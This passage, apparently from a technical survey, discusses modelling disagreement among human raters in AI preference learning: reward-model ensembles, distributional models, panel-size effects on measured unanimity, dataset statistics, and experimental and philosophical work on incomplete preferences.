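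The benchmark is weaker than it seems, because it treats each verdict of the single function as a predicted share of 0% or 100%, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict shares in between. In the running example, the Bradley–Terry model's error is 0.023, a quarter of the error of the best all-or-nothing function. The experiment therefore supports using several functions instead of one fixed ranking, but it doesn't show that an ensemble predicts shares better than an ordinary reward model. An ensemble also provides several complete rankings, each of which a developer can use to train a separate language model.

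Halpern and colleagues checked that the rankings differ by having every function in an ensemble rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings clearly differed, though least for Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset. The functions' top-ranked responses differed mainly in tone and emphasis. For example, on a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, each of the five functions shown ranked a cautious, neutral reply highest. The ensembles may have captured differences in stylistic taste more than differences in values.

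Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting language models. A system can show the user answers from all of them, pick the model that suits the user, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights. In the running example, the random choice gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. Rater 2 then expects 3.3 points, less than the 4 points from C, so the random choice isn't one of the lotteries that every rater prefers to C.

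In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe an alternative that still aggregates the raters' rewards. They build a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. In the example, the portfolio for the average-score and lowest-score rules would be A and C. People can then choose a policy from the portfolio without first agreeing on a rule.

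### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

Suppose half the raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. The raters then split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if half rank the answers a, c, b and the other half b, c, a. Answer b is nobody's favorite in the first population but the favorite of half the raters in the second, and no amount of anonymous pairwise data can distinguish the two populations.

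The running example has the same problem. These two panels produce identical shares on all six pairs:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual panel | A, C, D, B | B, C, D, A | A, C, D, B |
| Alternative panel | A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | A, C, D, B |

An ensemble modelled on either panel is perfectly calibrated, but the rater who doesn't put A first wants B in the actual panel and C in the alternative one. A system that offers the highest-scoring answer under each function could therefore offer the minority an answer that none of them would choose.

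Comparisons of pairs supply too few numbers to determine how many raters hold each ranking. Three answers have six possible rankings, so describing the share of raters who hold each one takes five numbers, but the pairs supply only three. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that recovering the distribution of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses. Even rankings of three are not always enough. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, so the shares take 23 numbers, and the four groups of three supply at most 20. InstructGPT's raters already ranked several responses at a time, so such rankings are feasible to collect.

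The unanimity relation is easier to recover. It depends only on whether each share is 0, 1 or in between, so any two panels with the same shares have the same unanimity relation over the answers. In both panels in the table, the raters agree only that C is better than D. The shares don't determine the unanimity relation over lotteries, because comparisons of sure options don't show how far apart a rater's scores are.

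Even unanimity takes many raters to establish. If 10% of raters would dissent, a panel of three has a 73% chance of including no dissenters, and it takes 29 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Mistakes cause the opposite error, since a single one is enough to make a unanimous preference look like disagreement.

An even split could also come from raters who firmly prefer different answers, half for each, or from raters who are all undecided and guess because the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats what a split means as a more basic question than how many types of rater there are, and separates lasting differences between raters from responses that a forced choice hides. A third option on the form, such as "equally good" or "can't decide", would help distinguish these cases.

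### A set or a distribution

Unlike a set, a distribution over utility functions shows what share of raters holds each one. It therefore supports majority rule and a 90 per cent rule as well as unanimity, and ignoring the weights gives the set.

However, a good estimate of the distribution can be a bad estimate of the set. In the panel with a thousand extra copies of rater 1, dropping rater 2's function changes each share by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the ensemble remains almost perfectly calibrated, but the five pairs that rater 2 had blocked now look unanimous. Small ensembles routinely miss rare views in this way. If 1% of raters hold some view, 25 raters drawn at random include none of them 78% of the time. The ensemble then keeps every unanimous verdict of the full population but adds others that the missing raters would have blocked. These extra verdicts hardly matter for estimating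 public opinion, but they matter a great deal if the missing raters are the ones who know that an answer is dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a distribution differently. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer its own distribution of scores instead of learning whole reward functions. In one version the scores of x are normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), and the predicted share of raters who prefer x to y is

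Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list.

They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model was not shown which standard applied to each comparison. With the normal version, the responses explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure revealed that the combined data mixed two standards.

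The spread of scores can also be used to judge replies more cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. The version with a fixed list of scores did so 13% of the time when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Judging replies this way is close to maximizing the lowest score.

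Using a separate distribution for each answer's score has the same defect as using intervals. Suppose three raters score A at 10, 0 and 7, and E at 9, −1 and 6, respectively. Every rater prefers A, but if the model treats the two answers' scores as independent, A beats E in only six of the nine combinations. An ensemble of whole reward functions avoids this because each function scores both answers.

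Comparisons also don't fully determine these models. For instance, doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no predicted share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a remedy that adds two coarse quality labels to the comparisons.

### What rater identities add

Developers can learn more if they know which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues study this case, assuming that raters belong to several types, each with its own reward function and Bradley–Terry noise. They look for a single policy that maximizes the average reward across raters. They choose the average because comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, and only weighted sums give the same ranking whatever those constants are.

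The noise in raters' choices determines the unit of reward, since raters with larger reward differences choose more consistently. Averaging the raters' rewards therefore treats a consistent rater as having strong preferences and a hesitant or careless one as having weak preferences. This is a substantial assumption about how to compare people, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms contain nothing like it.

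The average reward can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons. If we multiply every rater's rewards by 100, then add indifferent raters until the original raters make up 1% of the total, the average reward is unchanged, but nearly all the comparisons come from raters who choose at random. Any starting population, whatever its average ranking, produces almost the same data after this change.

Two comparisons from each rater help distinguish disagreement from guessing. If half the raters always prefer x and half always prefer y, a randomly chosen rater who judges the pair twice picks x both times with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if everyone guesses. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of comparisons by the same person and use it to estimate how much reward differences vary between raters. They then correct DPO for that variation, though only approximately.

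In the most informative data that Shirali and colleagues consider, a rater of every type judges every pair. A training objective that uses only the unanimous comparisons then finds the optimal policy. Suppose x leads y by 2 for one type and trails by 1 for another. The probability that both choose x is σ(2)σ(−1) ≈ 0.237, and the probability that both choose y is σ(−2)σ(1) ≈ 0.087. The log of the ratio between them is 1, the sum of the two leads. Developers can therefore learn the average lead from unanimous choices even though the two types' preferences conflict. But if there are ten types and each is equally likely to choose either option, only about 0.2% of comparisons are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any objective of this general form that finds the optimal policy has to discard all the other comparisons. To use them, developers have to train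 a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

Separate models also need enough data from each person. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports tests in which each member of an ensemble learned from particular raters. This approach improved the match to raters' opinions on two datasets where each rater had supplied many labels. It did worse on a dataset whose labels were spread unevenly over 670 raters, and on another with only three raters.

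Other methods share information between raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one that uses ideal-point models from political science, which place people with different preferences in a shared low-dimensional space. Low-rank reward modeling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, learns a small number of basis reward functions and represents each rater as a weighted combination of them. If the weights are nonnegative, every rater accepts any ranking on which all the basis functions agree. The converse can fail because the basis functions may be more extreme than any actual rater and so disagree where the raters agree.

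*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) presents a method that learns such a basis without rater identities and then fits a new user's weights from a few comparisons. The new user's answers supply some of the information missing from the anonymous data, but they can't always repair a wrong basis. Suppose the users actually rank three answers a, b, c or c, b, a, but the method has learned one function that scores a, b and c at 2, 0 and 1 and another that scores them at 0, 2 and 1. These functions match the anonymous data perfectly. But every weighted average of them scores c at 1, halfway between a and b, so no weights can fit a user who ranks b in the middle, however many questions that user answers.

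## How often raters disagree, and in what pattern

A few reward functions can describe a population only if the same people side together on prompt after prompt, so that each side can have its own function. Datasets in which several raters judge the same item offer some evidence of whether this happens, but what they appear to show depends heavily on how many raters judged each item.

### Unanimity and panel size

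Suppose a share p of all potential raters prefers x to y, and n random raters compare the two. Each of them independently sides with the majority view with probability p, so the probability that they all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that they all hold the majority view, and the second is the chance that they all hold the minority view.

| Share with the majority view | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters |
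|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 75% | 44% | 24% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

The same population can therefore look fairly united if a developer hires three raters per pair, but deeply divided if the developer hires ten.

The formula describes a single pair, and p varies from pair to pair. Suppose nobody disputes half the pairs in a dataset, and the other half split the population evenly. The average majority is still 75%, but three raters now agree on 62.5% of pairs, five on 53% and ten on 50%. Votes on a pair are no longer independent across the dataset, because one rater's vote is a clue to whether the pair is disputed. As the panel grows, the rate of unanimity levels off at the share of undisputed pairs instead of falling toward zero. How fast it falls therefore indicates whether dissent is spread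 thinly over all pairs or concentrated in some.

Votes can depend on one another for other reasons too. Raters who had the same training or who see each other's answers will agree more often than random members of the population. A panel with one member from each of two opposed camps will agree less often.

Small panels also make majorities look larger than they are. If four raters each choose between two options by tossing a coin, all four agree one time in eight, they split three to one half the time, and otherwise they split evenly. The average majority is then 69%, even though no rater has a preference. The table compares this coin-toss baseline with the average majorities that Halpern and colleagues reported for their four datasets.

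| Dataset | Judges per pair | Average majority | Coin-toss baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | about 72% |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.56 | 84% | about 65% |

Only the last two are clearly above the baseline, and the judges in PersonalLLM are reward models rather than people. MultiPref is below the baseline, which can't happen on average if raters vote independently between two options, whatever they think. This is probably because its raters could call a pair a tie, which pulls the recorded share toward one half. HelpSteer2's raters could also give two answers the same score. The low averages therefore don't show that raters were guessing, but they are also a poor estimate of the size of the real minority.

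### How many pairs divide raters

Some well-known datasets can't show disagreement about a particular answer because each prompt had only one rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points this out about Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The same is true of PRISM, a 2024 dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people. PRISM records who made each comparison, so it can show that people have different tastes, but not how a group would divide over one pair of answers.

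In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more raters than the usual three to five. They had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 raters each, from India and the United States. Unanimity is almost useless as a measure of agreement in panels this large, since 104 raters would all agree on only 35% of items even if just 1% of the population dissented on each. But researchers can draw small panels from the full set to see what three to five raters would have found.

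The team also removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. One rater can block a verdict under the unanimity relation, so whoever sets such a filter decides which raters can do this.

The best-known figures for ordinary chatbot answers come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the published version of HelpSteer2 had left out. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters had significant preferences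 on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Raters were not unanimous on all of the remaining 61% and 76% of pairs, because the definition leaves out pairs on which raters had only slight preferences in opposite directions. The unanimity relation would leave those pairs unranked too.

Four raters also miss many disputes. If we assume for simplicity that the 39% were all the pairs in MultiPref on which the four raters split, the data are compatible with two cases. If every pair had a minority of the same size, that minority would be about 12% of the population, and ten raters would split on 71% of pairs. If some pairs instead split the population evenly and nobody disputed the rest, ten raters would split on 45%.

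Later datasets make it easier to tell such cases apart. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten raters chose the best of four answers.

Disagreement also varies with the task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports 78.1% pairwise agreement among raters who compared how AI agents handled private information. At that rate, three raters would be unanimous on at least 67% of comparisons, because when three raters don't all agree, at most one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that the shares of unanimous verdicts and narrow majorities differed significantly even among four datasets about content moderation.

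Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked information (kappa 0.558) and 75.8% of the time on whether it omitted some (kappa 0.120). Raters marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people who answered at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. A low kappa can therefore reflect a rare label rather than frequent disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

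### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement to the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the raters (including their backgrounds, tastes and mistakes). Each source can produce systematic or random variation, and a model can learn only the systematic part.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. These were the most common:

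| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' personal preferences rather than their mistakes. The evidence is suggestive but limited. They inferred the causes from the answers, and when they independently labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with kappas just below 0.6. Answers to the same prompt often differ in length, so length could look like a cause of disagreement even where it had no effect. A stronger test would check whether pairs that divide raters differ in length more than pairs that don't, or whether the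 same raters keep choosing the shorter answer. Community Alignment offers more direct evidence about motives, because raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons.

Some votes may split because the two answers don't really differ. Padmakumar and colleagues found that in 26 of their 150 pairs, the answers were essentially paraphrases of each other. A three-to-two vote on such a pair is weak evidence about anyone's values.

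Raters may also find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians about 107 prompts on locally contested topics. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could mark any number of the answers as acceptable. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two raters. Chua and colleagues argue that the usual forced choice can create a winner where several answers have majority support.

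The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If each rater had accepted any answer with a 65% chance, whatever it said, a given answer would have won over at least two of three raters with probability

0.65³ + 3 · 0.65² · 0.35 ≈ 0.72.

At least two of the three answers would then have done so on about 80% of prompts. Raters who accepted answers indiscriminately would therefore produce the same headline figure. The reasons raters wrote down are better evidence that they were responding to the content.

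Raters in the study accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, which a forced choice can hide. Two people who would both accept either A or B may pick different ones and appear to disagree. But a rater who accepts both answers doesn't necessarily consider them equally good.

Disagreement also arises because good principles conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favored. The pairs of answers came from two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). Principles favored different answers on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favored an answer or all those that did favored the same one.

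When principles conflicted, people tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over helpfulness and free speech, but no principle always took priority. Two raters who accept every principle on the list can therefore disagree because they weigh the principles differently. A set of weighted utility functions describes this kind of disagreement well.

When the principles all favored the same choice, human labels still went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH and 14.4% in PKU. This would never happen if raters' preferences were positively weighted sums of the principles. Some of these labels may be mistakes, and others may rest on considerations missing from the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle requires, and a single principle counted as a "consensus" if the others were neutral. GPT-4o's own choices went against its consensus less than 1% of the time,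 but this mainly shows that its choices are consistent with its own judgments of the principles.

### A few viewpoints or many

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts two ways to model differences between raters. The simpler one gives each rater a single number for how closely their choices follow one shared ranking, so it allows for careless raters but not for raters who want different things. The other links information about raters to their preferences through a low-rank matrix, which lets preferences vary along only a few dimensions.

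By Halpern and colleagues' bound of 1/(4k) for k functions, some set of six functions always brings the average squared error down to about 0.04, even if every rater has a different view. So the success of the small ensembles they trained in fitting the shares of votes doesn't show that raters hold only a few viewpoints, or that the fitted functions resemble anyone's preferences.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked for a pattern more directly by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday chatbot prompts. Each person saw 20 prompts and, for each, chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to vary along a known dimension of values. For most prompts, they used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic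 and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

In every country, people's average choices varied widely on both dimensions, but they clustered around the middle instead of forming separate groups. Some of that spread must be noise, because each person's score on a dimension is based on only about seven choices, and someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would often score far from the middle. The survey shows that people disagree about these two dimensions, but it doesn't show that they explain most disagreement in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the answers to differ on them.

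The survey also suggests that existing datasets understate disagreement. When the team independently sampled four answers from each of 21 language models, the four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Raters can't show a preference for an answer they never see, so a high rate of unanimity may mean only that the answers were alike.

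Current models can partly predict from the text alone whether an item will divide people, so there is some regularity in what people disagree about. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings. Items with two opposed camps were the hardest to predict, and models often underestimated the opposition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' best model could tell a strongly divided pair from another pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

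### How much groups explain

A developer might hope to use one utility function for each demographic group. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has unusually good data for testing whether this would work, because the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts. They also recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, which they condensed into three factors.

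Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. For example, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and more educated raters gave lower ones.

Even these small figures may overstate how much traits explain about preferences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation between items, variation between raters, and interactions between the two. Variation between raters includes general strictness. Someone who rates every prompt ten points higher than everyone else still ranks them in the same order, just as adding a constant to a utility function leaves the preference unchanged. Only the interactions can make two people rank a pair differently. Li and colleagues found only small interactions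 between traits and prompts. For instance, political affiliation slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

Groups can differ in important ways even when group membership explains little of the variance in votes. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer x to y. The groups have opposite majorities, but membership explains only 4% of the variance in individual votes, because the gap between the groups is small compared with the disagreement within each one. Chua and colleagues cite a wider gap from a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, in which 73% of Malay respondents supported keeping special privileges for certain ethnic groups, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment. If these two groups were equal in size, membership would still explain only about 15% of the variance.

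Group averages are useful for checking whether a system serves one group worse than another, but they are poor substitutes for individual raters' judgments. A set with one utility function per group would represent each group as unanimous and miss most of the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Groups can also differ in how much their members agree with one another. In a study by Aroyo and colleagues, the racial group that agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a measure of reliability, while White raters agreed most by two other measures, one of which was the average share who chose the most popular label. These comparisons are uncertain because each racial group had only 13 to 25 raters.

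### Which disagreements fit the model

The model fits best when people have steady tastes that apply to many prompts. Suppose everyone agrees about accuracy, but some people like long answers and others like short ones. Their utility functions then lie between two extremes, and those two extremes are enough to represent the unanimity relation. The model is therefore consistent with the survey's clustering around the middle.

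The number of functions needed grows quickly with the number of independent tastes. If people differ in how much they value length, formality and technical detail, and every combination of high and low occurs, there are eight extreme types. With ten such tastes there are 1,024. A low-rank model can represent this variation more compactly by storing the tastes instead of the extreme types.

A few utility functions can predict disagreement about style only if people's tastes carry over from one prompt to the next. Someone may want a short answer about a necklace and a long one about a legal problem. A utility function can take the prompt into account, but a few functions won't be enough if each person's taste for length changes differently from prompt to prompt.

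Disagreements over vague prompts fit this model less well. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* asks a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other begins to imitate its command line. Raters who disagree about these answers may want the same thing from a chatbot but have understood the request differently. If so, a clearer prompt would end the disagreement, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a lasting difference in values.

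Misunderstandings also don't carry over from one prompt to another. Suppose each of ten unrelated prompts has two plausible readings. Raters could then interpret the ten in 1,024 ways, and those who share a reading of one prompt need not share a reading of the next. Two utility functions could still match an even split on every prompt, but they would wrongly imply that the same people always agree with each other. Detecting this error requires records of which rater made each choice.

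Unclear instructions cause a similar problem. If the instructions don't say whether a polite refusal counts as helpful, raters have to decide for themselves, so their votes partly reflect how they read the instructions. Developers can remove this kind of disagreement by rewriting the instructions, but a real conflict of values would remain.

Repeated questions help to separate lasting disagreement from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* scores a choice of x as 1 and a choice of y as −1, and defines persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between raters' average choices. It proves that

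(how often two different raters disagree) − (how often one rater disagrees with himself or herself) = τ/2.

Suppose raters choose x 75% of the time overall, so that two random raters disagree 37.5% of the time. If no rater ever changes an answer when asked again, all of that disagreement is persistent. If raters also contradict their own earlier answers 37.5% of the time, none of it is persistent, and everyone may have the same weak leaning toward x. Even when τ is high, raters may not differ in values, because someone can misread a prompt the same way twice.

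## Indecision and inconsistency within a single rater

So far, each rater has had one utility function, or a fixed set of them if undecided. A rater with one function should answer a repeated question the same way, apart from slips and ties. With a fixed set, the answer can change, but only on pairs that the set leaves unranked. Real people hesitate and contradict themselves more than either model allows, and in a panel's data both hesitation and inconsistency can look like disagreement among raters.

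### Experiments on indecision

An experimenter who makes people choose can't detect indecision, because someone with no preference still picks an option. If people are allowed to decline, those who find the two options equally good may decline too, so declining doesn't reliably indicate indecision.

One way to tell indecision from indifference is to reward people for choosing early. In the design that Danan (2005) describes in *Dissertation Abstract*, participants attended two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery. They could commit in the first session and earn a small bonus, or wait until the second. People who find the options equally good would do better to commit and take the bonus, so indifference can't explain waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, report that preferences were significantly incomplete by this test. In *Are preferences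 incomplete?*, their earlier study of choices among menus of lotteries, two thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the theory showed some incompleteness. The average was about 17% on a measure that is zero for complete preferences.

However, someone with a clear preference today might also pay to wait, in case they learn something or change their mind before the second session. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that treating postponement as indecision assumes the two are linked. Their experiment instead repeats the small-improvement test many times. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen color from one of two urns. The first held 100 balls in a known mix, which changed by five balls from one question to the next, and the second held an unknown mix. In each of 21 questions, participants could choose either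 urn or a middle option, labeled as indifference, that left the choice to a fair random device.

Someone who finds the urns equally good when 40 balls in the known urn win should prefer the known urn when 45 do. Indifference can therefore explain at most one use of the middle option. Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% used it at least twice, mostly in consecutive questions. The researchers had excluded 20 others who chose an obviously worse option in the first or last question, but including them gave similar results. When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of participants used the middle option at most once, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the repeated use.

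A range of beliefs explains the pattern well. People who put the unknown urn's chance of winning between 33% and 47% can't rank it against a known urn with a 35%, 40% or 45% chance. If the unknown urn's prize rises to €20, the range of known urns they can't rank it against should shift to higher chances, and it did in a further experiment.

But people might also choose the random device because they like to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed another task to separate the two explanations. Among participants with the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as though their preferences were incomplete and a third as though they liked randomizing. The behavior of the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the pattern, so perhaps a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

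Newer experiments also examine why people randomize. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) identify the choices that broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and treat any others as signs of indecision. They attribute deliberate randomization to a combination of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) finds that less than 15% of observations fit a real preference for mixing, which suggests that hedging is a minor cause.

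### Asking people directly

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave people a "don't know" option. Their 639 main participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, participants could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the answers to estimate what each person would choose in a question they never saw, and could pay them based on that estimated choice. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate.

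About 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seem to have distinguished it from "the same". When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. "Don't know" answers also tended to involve gambles with more different payoffs than "the same" answers did. In a separate test with 200 people, the researchers hid some payoffs or wrote them as awkward formulas, and 76% said "don't know" at least once. Comparing two long answers, as raters do, is more like this harder test than like comparing the simple gambles.

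The indecision seems to have come mainly from tastes. Among people unsure of the chance of a verb, 43% said "don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Giving other participants the exact probability left the figure almost unchanged, at 37%. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, by contrast, repeated randomizing nearly disappeared once participants knew the odds. People may randomize mainly when they lack information, but say "don't know" when they can't decide how much risk to accept.

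The measured rate of indecision also depends on the consequences of admitting it. In early experiments described by Nielsen and Rigotti, saying "I do not know" let the experimenter choose for the participant, and about 10% of participants showed indecision. In another study, 87% said they were unsure about some choices, but for payment they still had to state a preference. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants chose among real headsets and could pay a small cost to defer the choice, which 35% did. For most people who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than a model with complete ones.

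Indifference is common too. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could reveal ties by choosing several options at once. Of the participants whose preferences the study recovered this way, 83% found at least two different options equally good.

These experiments give some support to modeling an undecided person by a set of utility functions. If someone can't rank gambles p and r, at least one function in their set values p at least as highly as r. That function puts an even higher value on any gamble that always pays more than p, so the model predicts that the person won't prefer r to that gamble. When Nielsen and Rigotti's participants stated a preference in such cases, it agreed with the prediction 87% of the time. The corresponding prediction for gambles that pay less than p held 78% of the time. But the predictions held about as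 often when participants had answered "the same" for p and r, so the results don't specifically favor a set over a single function. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a more direct test, which measures each person's utility as a range and checks whether several functions can account for their choices.

### What indecision might mean

Suppose the three rows of scores in the running example belong to one person, who can't rank A against B. Philosophers disagree about what the rows would then represent.

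Isaac Levi interprets the utility functions in the set as values that the person has not reconciled. One function might prioritize accuracy and another kindness. Averages of these functions are possible compromises, so they also belong in the set, which makes it convex. The person may have to choose before resolving the conflict, so choosing one option does not show that they have resolved it in that option's favor.

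Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from the permissible preference rankings, meaning those a reasonable person may have. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, as with C and D. Two options are on a par if the first is higher in one permissible ranking and the second is higher in another, as with A and B. A set of utility functions represents this well, but Rabinowicz also allows permissible rankings to have gaps. He calls two options incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked, and no set of complete rankings can represent that case.

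John Broome attributes many hard comparisons to vagueness. On this view, each row is a way of making "better" precise, and A is definitely better than B only if every row ranks A above B. The definite rankings are the same as before. But every row ranks A and B one way or the other, so on a standard account of vagueness it is true that one of them is at least as good as the other. This would be false if they were incomparable.

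Ruth Chang's fourth relation, parity, is harder to represent. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with Chang's example of apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone who has tasted both may find neither tastier, even though no relevant fact is missing. The small-improvement test can show that they aren't equally tasty either, and Chang concludes that they are on a par, which is a way of being comparable. A set of utility functions can leave them unranked, but it doesn't show whether they are on a par or incomparable.

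Chang also thinks that people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the pie might then choose it every time, even though nothing favored it before. A model of this process would have to change the person's set of utility functions when they commit.

Goodman argues that hard choices limit what AI systems can decide, because machine learning reduces a problem to a single number to optimize. A set of utility functions avoids that reduction, but Goodman holds that only people can make the commitment that settles a hard choice.

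### Asking the same person twice

Nielsen and Rigotti also had every participant compare the same gambles without the "same" and "don't know" options. On pairs where people had stated a clear preference, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time. If a person's set of utility functions is fixed, these reversals can only be errors.

About 95% of participants reversed at least one preference. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal indecision that people don't notice, and when they count these reversals, they find incomplete preferences in 98% of participants. But a small error rate could lead nearly as many participants to reverse a preference. Someone who states about 45 clear preferences and has a 6% chance of reversing each one has a 94% chance of reversing at least one. Errors seem to have been fairly common, since when one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants failed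 to prefer it 11% of the time.

Reversals were most common on the pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8. This pattern fits hidden indecision, though people may also make more mistakes when two gambles are almost equally attractive.

Other changes are hard to dismiss as slips. Nielsen and Rigotti cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which about 70% of participants varied their choices when asked the same question several times, even though they knew it was being repeated. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) describe a large body of research in which people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again.

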